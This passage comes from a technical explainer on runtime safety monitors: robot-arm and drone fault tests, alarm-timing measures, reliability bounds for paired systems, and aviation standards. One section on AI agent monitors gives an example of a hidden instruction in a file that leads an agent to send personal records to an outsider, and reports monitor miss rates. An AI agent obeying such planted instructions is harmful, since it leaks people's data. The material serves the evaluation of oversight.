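Cao, Wu and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm in LIBERO. The arm's neural-network controller, π0.5, had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The safe set was a box around the workspace. For each task, they trained a certificate on 20 runs without faults and 120 constructed unsafe states.

They then introduced six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and a fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Each fault occurred in 30 runs of up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

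With the stop, the arm left the workspace in 19 of the 180 faulty runs (10.56 per cent), down from 83 (46.11 per cent) without it. This result depends on the alarm threshold. When α is 0.1, the standard threshold is a score of 10 throughout the run. An *impatient* threshold starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10, while a *patient* one starts at about 546 and falls to 10.

| Setting | Upper limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left despite the stop |
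|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 27% | 76% | 19 (10.56%) |
| Standard | 10% | 73% | 40 (22.22%) |
| Patient | 10% | 35% | 65 (36.11%) |

The best result therefore comes from a setting whose guarantee allows false alarms in up to 27 per cent of runs. None of the 30 runs without faults triggered an alarm in any setting, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10 per cent. Cao, Wu and colleagues also proved that a threshold fixed in advance keeps the false-alarm rate within α for every possible system only if the threshold never falls below 1/α. With this method, a builder who lowers the threshold to get earlier alarms must accept a weaker limit on false alarms.

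Some faults drove the arm out of the workspace before the monitor had collected enough evidence to raise an alarm, even at the quicker alarm setting. With the 25-newton push in the drawer task, or the two larger rotations in the bowl task, the arm sometimes left within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds. When an alarm did come before an exit, the median lead was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. A heavy real arm would need part of that time to stop.

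The stop also interrupted runs that would have stayed inside the box. The 10-newton push never drove the arm out of the box, but the monitor raised an alarm in half of the runs with that push, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. Staying inside the box is also a narrow definition of safety, because an arm can break a glass without leaving the box.

After the tests, the researchers used extra runs with each fault to estimate how the arm responded to commands, then corrected the commands. With this correction, only one of the 180 runs left the workspace, and 101 completed the task, up from 12 before. The extra runs took place before the correction, so it could not protect them.

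### Measuring whether an alarm came in time

Many accuracy scores count a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point before the run ends. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, use a stricter measure for monitors of AI agents. They mark three steps in the record of each harmful run:

- The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- The *boundary* is the step that breaks the rules.
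- The *last preventable step* is the latest one at which an intervention still prevents the harm.

Suppose an agent reads personal records for an authorised report, then finds an instruction hidden in a file to send the records to an outsider. The signal occurs when the agent reads that instruction. If the agent's rules forbid copying the records into an outside message, the agent crosses the boundary when it copies them, and sending the message is the last preventable step. An alarm while the agent was first reading the records would have blocked legitimate work.

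Gu and colleagues trained a language model, StepSafe, to read each action an agent proposes and, before the agent carries it out, allow it, ask for clarification or stop it. They counted a harmful run as missed if the monitor had not intervened by the last preventable step. The table shows results for some of the monitors on five collections totaling 4,033 recorded runs.

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed or caught too late | Harmless runs left alone |
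|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |

The two monitors that missed the fewest harmful runs also interrupted most of the harmless ones. In a separate analysis of timing, the smaller StepSafe model first intervened at the last step where the harm was still preventable in 30 per cent of harmful runs, and one step earlier in 29 per cent. In 20 per cent it intervened earlier still, sometimes because of an action unrelated to the later harm. In the remaining 21 per cent it intervened too late or not at all.

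Unlike a moving car, an agent can usually wait while a monitor reads its next action, so its time budget is measured in steps. The scores come from recordings, in which an intervention could not change what the agent did next. They rest on the assumptions that the annotators marked the right step and that an intervention there would have worked.

For robots, Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measured earliness relative to the length of the run. Their *time-weighted accuracy* is

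½ × (average credit for failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm)

A failed run gets a credit of 1 − *t*/*T* if the alarm comes at step *t* of *T*, and 0 if no alarm comes. In a 100-step run, an alarm at step 20 gives a credit of 0.8 and an alarm at step 80 gives 0.2. On a real robot arm performing tasks that were new to the monitor, the time-weighted score was 0.80 for moving cubes and 0.88 for kitchen tasks. Without the time weighting, the scores were 0.91 and 0.97.

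This measure gives earlier alarms higher scores but does not show whether they came in time. If a cup hits the floor at step 15, an alarm at step 20 scores 0.8 even though it is too late to help. If the cup starts to slip at step 70 and falls at step 90, an alarm at step 75 scores only 0.25 even though it leaves 15 steps to act. Park and colleagues also compared the alarms with the start of each failure, which the language model GPT-5.2 had marked in videos of simulated runs. Their monitor generally raised alarms near that point. This comparison is more useful, but the start of a failure is not the same as the last moment when it can be prevented. When a cup starts to slip, the robot may still be able to tighten its grip, or it may already be too late to stop the fall.

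A builder who knows the last preventable moment can calculate the time to spare for each test failure:

time to spare = last preventable moment − (time of alarm + switching time)

A negative result means that the fallback took over too late. The share of negative results matters more than the average, because ample time in one failure does not make up for a collision in another. The count should also include failures that the monitor missed. The median lead of 52 steps in the robot-arm experiment, for example, covers only exits that came after an alarm.

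### Staying safe before the alarm

Conventional enforcement software changes a system's behaviour only when the system is about to break a rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, warn that this may be too late for a learning system. In the physical world, the software has to plan far enough ahead to prevent the violation, and how far ahead may be unknown. It therefore needs a model of how the system's surroundings can behave.

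Suppose a change *d* occurs at time *c* and the fallback takes control at time τ. The system stays safe throughout if, for every change *d* that the designers allow for,

*x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* from *c* to τ, and *x*(τ) ∈ *R*_d

*S* is the safe set, and *R*_d is the recoverable region with the change present. The first condition rules out harm before the fallback acts, and the second ensures that the fallback takes over while it can still keep the system safe. In the example where the lorry was 40 metres away and the car's brakes were at half strength, the car met the first condition but not the second.

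A statistical alarm cannot guarantee either condition for every run, because the detection delay has no upper limit. The alternative is to keep a constant margin large enough for the worst allowed change, which would have saved the van with weakened brakes. At 15 m/s, a car with a constant margin for half-strength brakes has to switch to its fallback while it still has 40.5 metres in which to stop, 3 metres for switching and 37.5 for braking. It can then stop in time even if no monitor detects that the brakes have weakened.

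### Checking the margin during flight

A margin of this kind is only as reliable as the designers' estimate of the worst case. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, therefore combined a worst-case margin with a running check of the estimate. They tested the method on real four-rotor drones.

Their model treats every effect it leaves out, such as an unexpected upward or downward acceleration, as a disturbance, and assumes that the disturbance stays within a stated range. The researchers then solve a game between two players, a safe controller that steers the drone away from the floor and ceiling and a disturbance that pushes it toward them. The solution gives *V*(*x*), the smallest clearance the drone will ever have from state *x* if both players play perfectly. The states where *V*(*x*) is zero or more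 form the recoverable region. For the car, *V*(*x*) would be the gap left after stopping with the weakest brakes allowed.

During flight, the software measures the actual disturbance and calculates *p*(*x*), the probability that the true disturbance at the present state lies within the assumed range. The learned controller keeps control only while

*V*(*x*) > 0 and *p*(*x*) > *p*₀

where *p*₀ is a threshold that the designers choose. Otherwise the safe controller takes over. The second condition lets it act while the drone still appears to have plenty of room, if the calculation of that room has become doubtful.

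All states with the same value of *V* form a boundary around the safer states. Fisac and colleagues proved that if the assumed range is right at every point on one such boundary, the safe controller can keep the drone inside it, however wrong the model is elsewhere. Checking a whole boundary is difficult because the available methods could calculate the joint probability for only about 25 points. In the flights, the software checked only the drone's present state. That check guarantees only that the safe controller will keep *V* from falling at that moment with a probability of at least *p*(*x*).

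In the first experiment, the learned controller started with all its settings at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The safe controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall above the floor. The safe controller intervened repeatedly until the learned controller could climb, after about 40 seconds. By 60 seconds, the drone was roughly following its planned path. The drone never crashed, but the interventions slowed the learning because flight under the safe controller provided little information about the learned one.

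The second experiment showed the risk of narrowing the range too soon. After ten seconds of flight, the software replaced its cautious range with one estimated from little data, which made the recoverable region too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the new limits. The running check then kept the drone away from the floor until the software had collected more data and calculated a smaller region.

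In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that blew across the drone's path and affected the drone more strongly near the floor. They had assumed a disturbance of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, which was more than enough to cover the model's errors before the fan started. The drone hit the floor repeatedly without the runtime check, but when the check was running, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

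This is good evidence that a running check can help against a change the designers did not include, but it comes from a single set-up that favoured the check. The airflow grew stronger towards the floor, so the drone could measure a mild effect before it met a dangerous one. The mathematics also assumes that the disturbance depends on the drone's state and varies smoothly with it, whereas a rotor can fail instantly, with no milder effect to measure first. Calculating *V* also becomes much harder as the number of variables grows, and these flights involved only two, altitude and vertical speed.

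### The cost of a margin and the changes it leaves out

A larger margin protects against more changes but restricts the system even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the car's sensors cover only 25 metres ahead and it needs 0.2 seconds to switch to its fallback. With a margin based on full brakes, it can drive at up to 58 km/h and still stop within that distance. Allowing for half-strength brakes lowers the limit to 42 km/h, and allowing for ice, with a braking rate of 1 m/s², lowers it to 25 km/h. The car would have to keep to the lowest limit on every dry day unless it had reliable evidence that there was no ice.

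The margin only has to cover what can change before the fallback acts, so slow changes need much less of it than sudden ones. If brake pads lose 20 per cent of their force evenly over 2,000 trips, they lose 5 per cent in 500 trips, which adds about one metre to the braking distance from 15 m/s. A burst line that removes half the braking force adds almost 19 metres at once. A brake test every 500 trips would limit how long wear could go unnoticed, which a statistical alarm cannot do. A builder can therefore leave wear largely to monitoring and regular tests, and keep most of the margin for sudden faults.

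No safety margin covers every failure. A car that had to be safe even after losing all its braking force could not drive towards anything, so its designers have to decide that some failures are too unlikely to allow for. If one of them happens anyway, the guarantee no longer applies. The monitor may still raise an alarm, but the alarm will help only if the car has enough room and some way to stop.

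## Testing the monitor and judging how much safety it adds

Designers who test a monitor against every failure they know of may not learn how it handles one they did not foresee. They can learn more about this if other people choose the test faults and keep them secret. Testers also have to measure how much safer the monitor makes the system, which depends on whether the monitor and the system tend to fail in the same situations.

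### A test with hidden faults

1. Write down what counts as a failure before anyone runs a test. For the delivery van it might be a stop more than a metre beyond the intended point. The criterion must not refer to the monitor's own signals, or the monitor will help to mark its own test.
2. Freeze the monitor, its thresholds and the fallback.
3. Ask people who did not work on the monitor to choose the faults. They should include whole kinds of fault that the designers never used, and not only new examples of familiar ones.
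4. Add harmless changes, such as new tyres or a different route, and runs with no change at all.
5. Run every scenario twice, with the monitor connected and disconnected. The run without it shows whether the change was harmful.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes such paired runs in simulators, where a failure can't hurt anyone. Each pair has one of four outcomes.

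| | Harm without the monitor | No harm without the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with the monitor | Missed, or caught too late | The monitor caused the harm |
| No harm with the monitor | Harm prevented | No effect, or a needless intervention |

For AI agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a starting list of faults and mostly harmless changes. The faults include tools that time out or return errors, and the changes include reordered data fields, renamed parameters and reworded instructions. Designers can read this list, so the faults hidden from them have to go beyond it.

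Suppose the van's test gives these results:

| Runs | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 300 | 9 without an alarm, 12 with an alarm that came too late |
| Harmless change | 200 | 30 alarms |
| No change | 500 | 5 alarms |

The monitor failed to give a timely alarm for 7 per cent of harmful changes. It raised alarms on 15 per cent of vans that still worked after a change and on 1 per cent of unchanged vans. A single accuracy figure of 94 per cent would hide these differences. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time may cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

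The mix of runs in a test also differs from the mix in service. If one trip in 10,000 involves a harmful change and the monitor raises a false alarm on about 1% of trips, a million trips contain 100 harmful changes and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the whole system. *Safety gain* is the hazard that the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is what remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work lost to its interventions. Dario and colleagues applied them to their runway detector, which made errors on about 20 per cent of pictures. Their monitors combined removed about half of these errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If every picture counts equally, the system lost roughly three correct results for each error it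 avoided. That may be acceptable if a pilot can take over, but not if the aircraft needs the detector to land.

### Why accuracy on known faults says little about new ones

A monitor trained on the van's records may learn that a leaking brake line produces a particular pressure curve. It scores well on later leaks from the same van because they produce similar curves. That score is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a leak on another model of van, and even weaker evidence that it would detect a seized brake.

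*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) measured this effect for tools that diagnose why the training of a neural network has gone wrong. *Balanced accuracy*, which gives each class of case equal weight, was 0.19 higher on programs that the tool had seen in training than on new ones. Much of the gap came from patterns peculiar to each program. Some extra measurements improved diagnosis much more on familiar programs than on new ones, so a builder who tested only on familiar programs would have overestimated their value.

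Some tests place known types of failure in new components. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) held back 40 per cent of the components in which each type occurred. Two of the four methods became significantly worse, mainly because they relied on alerts that had appeared in training. The other two remained more stable. The test provides useful evidence of how methods handle known failures in new components, but it doesn't cover new kinds of failure.

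A monitor's ability to detect failures may carry over to new conditions better than its ability to identify them. In *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026), a monitor trained on one type of computing workload also detected approaching failures during two others. However, its accuracy in identifying the type of failure was only 34 to 47 per cent, and it classified unfamiliar failures as the known ones they resembled. A monitor that also selects the fallback could therefore detect a new failure but trigger the wrong response.

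Results for robots are also uneven. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested monitors on 300 robot journeys through an unfamiliar building. All the monitors did worse than before, and a classifier trained on labelled collisions failed to generalise. Park and colleagues tested a simple monitor that measures how far a robot's internal state lies from normal. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.78 on familiar kitchen tasks to 0.63 on new ones, but hardly changed in tests where the robot moved cubes. Tests on known faults can give good reason to reject a monitor, but one that passes them still needs further testing.

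### How many trials are enough

If the monitor's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the miss rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of failures therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss. The same claim needs about 470 trials if the monitor misses one failure, and about 630 if it misses two. A claim of under 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 trials without a miss.

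The trials must be independent. Suppose 300 trials consist of six faults repeated 50 times each, and the monitor either always or never catches a given fault. The test then contains only six independent trials, and the upper bound is 39 per cent. Varying the speed, load and weather makes a test more thorough, but 50 trials of a burst brake line still cover only one kind of failure.

If designers repair the monitor after it misses a fault, they can't count a second run on the same faults as a valid test, because they have now seen those faults. The next test needs new ones. In an adaptive system, learning can also make an old result obsolete.

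The bound covers only faults drawn from the same source as the test faults. If a share *u* of real failures are of kinds that this source never produces, the monitor might miss all of them. The upper bound on its overall miss rate is then

(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

With 300 trials and *u* at 10 per cent, this comes to 10.9 per cent, and a thousand times as many trials would reduce it only to about 10 per cent. Engineers cannot measure *u* from the test itself. They can estimate it roughly by collecting incidents from similar systems and checking how many of them the test's designers could have produced, but the next incident may be unlike any of these. Using several independent sources of faults, such as accident records, another company's engineers and an automated search, should reduce *u*.

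### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

Suppose the van's controller fails in one situation in 1,000, and its monitor would miss a failure in one situation in 100. If the two fail independently, both fail together in one situation in 100,000. But Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite repeated experiments showing that engineers cannot assume independence even for programs developed separately. Some situations are harder than others, so a situation that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail too.

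The table gives an example in which heavy snow makes both the controller and the monitor less reliable.

| Situation | Share of situations | Controller fails | Monitor would miss | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Heavy snow | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

The two fail together in about one situation in 4,000, which is 25 times the rate that multiplication suggests. In general,

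P(both fail) = *p*_A × *m*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where *p*_A and *m*_B are the average rates. θ_A and θ_B are the controller's and monitor's failure probabilities in each situation, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. It can be negative if the monitor is strongest where the controller is weakest, which is what a designer should aim for.

An assessor rarely knows the covariance but can do without it by measuring the monitor's miss rate on the controller's actual failures. In the example, the monitor misses 25 per cent of these, so the correct joint rate is 0.1 per cent × 25 per cent, or 0.025 per cent. A miss rate measured on artificial faults can be misleading. For example, if the engineers inject all their faults on clear days, they will find a miss rate close to 0.5 per cent.

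### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

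They call such a system *possibly perfect*. Perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters to safety, however long it runs. Let *p*_A be the probability that the main system fails when a dangerous situation requires it to act, and *p*_B the probability that the simple system is not perfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Harm requires both systems to fail.
2. If the simple system is perfect, this cannot happen.
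3. If it is not perfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time the main system does.
4. Harm is therefore no more likely than the combination "the main system fails this time and the simple system is imperfect".
5. Whether the simple system contains a flaw was settled when engineers built it. If *p*_A and *p*_B are known, a failure of the main system today does not alter the probability of that flaw, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

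P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

With *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 dangerous situations. The snow example used the same two numbers, but here 10⁻² is the probability that the simple system has any relevant flaw, which is much harder to establish than a miss rate of 1 per cent.

The bound also averages over whether the monitor has a flaw, which the assessor does not know. If 1,000 vans carry the same monitor, there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy has a flaw and a 1 per cent chance that every copy does. In the second case, the monitor might add no safety anywhere in the fleet.

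A statistical test such as CUSUM cannot be perfect, however carefully engineers code it, because noise will sometimes delay the alarm until it is too late. A fixed rule, such as the Simplex architecture's check on the braking distance, has a better chance of being perfect.

**Shared causes.** A faulty sensor or a misunderstood requirement can make both systems fail at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such causes, which makes the bound approximately *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use. The total in the example is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing *p*_A and *p*_B to 10⁻⁴ each would lower the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. At that point a separate sensor would add more safety than further work on either program.

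The same reasoning applies to failures per hour for a machine that operates continuously. If the van's controller breaks a safety requirement once in 1,000 hours and its monitor has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the product is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If a faulty sensor shared by the controller and monitor caused both to fail once in 100,000 hours, it would add 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times as much.

### When the monitor acts without cause

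A missed failure requires both the controller and the monitor to fail, but a *false activation* requires only a mistake by the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the total risk per hour as

*c*₁ × (rate of missed failures) + *c*₂ × (rate of false activations)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of each. If the monitor is imperfect in this respect, its rate of false activations is multiplied by the probability that it is imperfect. They suggest that when false activations are costly, this probability may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing that shows a low rate of false activations could relax the requirement to about 10⁻³.

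On 12 May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. Its monitoring system was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed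 the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s shows how designers can limit the harm from false activation. It takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for such systems under the headings "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The recovery manoeuvre must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a supporting part has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt it, and the system must record every activation. The monitor gives no protection in any of these exceptions, so a test should include them.

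### Uncertain estimates and imperfect specifications

Nobody knows *p*_A or *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. For example, a failure of the main system during testing may suggest that its developers misunderstood the task, which also casts doubt on the monitor. In 2013 Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a bound that holds however the beliefs are linked. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

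It is also hard to support a claim of perfection by testing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in a paper on paired safety systems, explain that a long run without failures fits a perfect program and one that fails extremely rarely equally well. Under the most cautious assumptions, even infinitely many successful tests do not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore replaced perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some small number ε. If *p*_B is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

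P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure in that time. With the earlier values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², this ε makes the bound 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times higher than with perfection. An ε of 10⁻⁶ lowers the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but by the 3/*n* rule, supporting that ε by testing alone would take about three million trials.

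A more serious objection for unforeseen failures is that a monitor can be perfect only with respect to the property it checks. The monitor on flight 903 worked exactly as specified, as did the check on Qantas flight 72. Littlewood and Rushby accept this and argue that how well a property matches the danger it represents varies between situations, so engineers should treat the match as a matter of reliability.

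The bound can include this mismatch. If *q* is the share of the main system's failures that do not violate the monitored property, then

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × (*p*_B + *q*)

With *q* at 5 per cent, the bound in the example rises from 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, and no proof about the monitor's code can reduce the added 5 × 10⁻⁵. Testing with hidden faults can estimate *q*. If 300 independent failures all violate the property, *q* is below about 1 per cent for failures from that source, and the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Proof therefore supports the claim that the monitor checks its property correctly, but the evidence that the property is the right one comes from testing.

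### Fixed monitors and learned ones

Engineers can analyse a short fixed rule completely, and its behaviour stays the same over time, which is valuable when the system it supervises keeps changing. They cannot make a comparable case that a learned monitor is perfect. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that a possibly perfect machine-learning model is unlikely to exist for any real task, because failures are too easy to find.

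A fixed rule needs a quantity that engineers can measure and a limit they can justify. Distance to an obstacle meets both conditions, but nobody has a short formula for predicting that a robot will fold a shirt badly. *ReAP* (2026), a learned monitor for robot arms, had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up a cube and 0.90 for stacking plates. If its miss and false alarm rates were equal, it would miss one failure in ten even for stacking plates. That accuracy is useful for deciding when to ask a person for help, but it is far from the rates in the reactor example.

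*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns human-readable rules from data. An engineer can reject a rule that makes no physical sense, but the rules may still be incomplete. In their safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into separate guards for the surroundings, the system's health and its behaviour.

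For most systems, it makes sense for a simple fixed rule to trigger the emergency fallback and for a learned monitor to trigger earlier, milder responses, such as slowing down. A mistake by the learned monitor then does little harm and cannot stop the fixed rule from acting. If no fixed rule can express the danger, the learned monitor has to trigger both kinds of response, and the safety claim should be correspondingly weaker.

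Learned monitors are also more likely to share weaknesses with the AI they supervise. A monitor trained on the same pictures as the van's camera system has probably seen equally little snow. If an object leaves no trace in the controller's internal activations, both the controller and a monitor that reads those activations may miss it. A language model that supervises an agent built on the same model may be misled by the same hidden instruction. A model from another company may help, but the two could still have been trained on much of the same text.

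Even a fixed monitor loses its independence if it uses data that the complex AI system has already processed. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that engineers would then have to develop the shared processing to the monitor's higher standard. Alternatively, they could build a separate, carefully checked function to prepare the monitor's inputs. In either case, the test should include faults in whatever the monitor and the AI still share. It should also compare the monitor's miss rate on the AI's own failures with its miss rate on injected ones. A much higher rate on the AI's own failures suggests shared weaknesses.

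### What the aviation standard requires

The standards organisation ASTM publishes F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), for aircraft that contain functions too complex for conventional certification. It describes an arrangement much like the Simplex architecture, with an input manager that checks data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The practice was written mainly for drones, but parts of it may apply to crewed aircraft. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

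The practice distinguishes mandatory requirements, marked "shall", from recommendations, marked "should".

| Subject | Status in F3269-21 |
|---|---|
| Develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to the level of assurance that the safety assessment sets | Mandatory |
| Measure and address every delay from sensor input to completed recovery | Mandatory |
| Work out where the protection applies, and use it only there | Mandatory |
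| Define safe bounds and a threshold for recovery | Mandatory |
| Detect and handle failures of the protective parts themselves | Mandatory |
| Define an acceptable false-alarm rate | Recommended |
| Prevent rapid switching between controllers | Recommended |
| Meet a stated maximum miss rate | Not included |
| Test with faults the designers have not seen | Not included |

The numbers are missing partly by design, because the practice is a framework for many kinds of aircraft and the required level of assurance comes from a safety assessment of each aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to draft the edition, explained in *ASTM F3269* that the protective parts need the same level of assurance that the function they supervise would need on its own. A learning autopilot whose failure could be catastrophic can therefore remain uncertified, but its monitor and fallback must meet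 the highest level.

The rule on where the protection applies is the most demanding for unforeseen failures. Designers must find all the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and all those in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and the aircraft may operate only where both sets of conditions overlap. This prevents a builder from relying on an alarm without a workable response. But designers establish the overlap before flight, from the conditions they have thought of, and damage can shrink it in flight. The practice also lets operators upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is convenient for a system that learns. Such upgrades make the evidence from a hidden-fault test more important, because the upgraded function may fail in ways the original could not.

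More specific rules may follow. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the European Union's aviation regulator was moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. In January 2025 ASTM began work on a guide, which is now in draft. Its premise is that existing standards for functions such as monitoring and alerting do not adequately cover failures that arise when parts are combined.

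### Questions for an assessor

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend looking for *defeaters*, reasons a safety claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. An assessor can look for them with these questions.

1. What counts as harm, and did someone fix the definition before the tests? Ask for the dated document.
2. Who chose the faults, and what kinds of fault could they not have produced? Compare the list with incidents on similar systems.
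3. How many independent faults did the test contain, and what upper bound on the miss rate follows? Count repeated runs of one fault as one.
4. How often did the monitor raise an alarm on a system that still worked, and what did each alarm cost? Include any harm that the fallback could cause.
5. In what share of harmful runs did the fallback take over in time? Late alarms count as misses.
6. What do the system, monitor and fallback share? Check sensors, power, processors, data preparation, training data and the people who wrote the requirements.
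7. If the argument relies on a perfect monitor, which property does it check perfectly? Ask for an example of harm that would leave this property intact.
8. What has changed since the test? If the system, the monitor or its baseline has learned anything, find out who decides when to test again.
9. What observation in service would show that the claimed miss rate is wrong? Someone independent of the monitor has to record failures that raised no alarm, because the monitor's own log cannot contain them.
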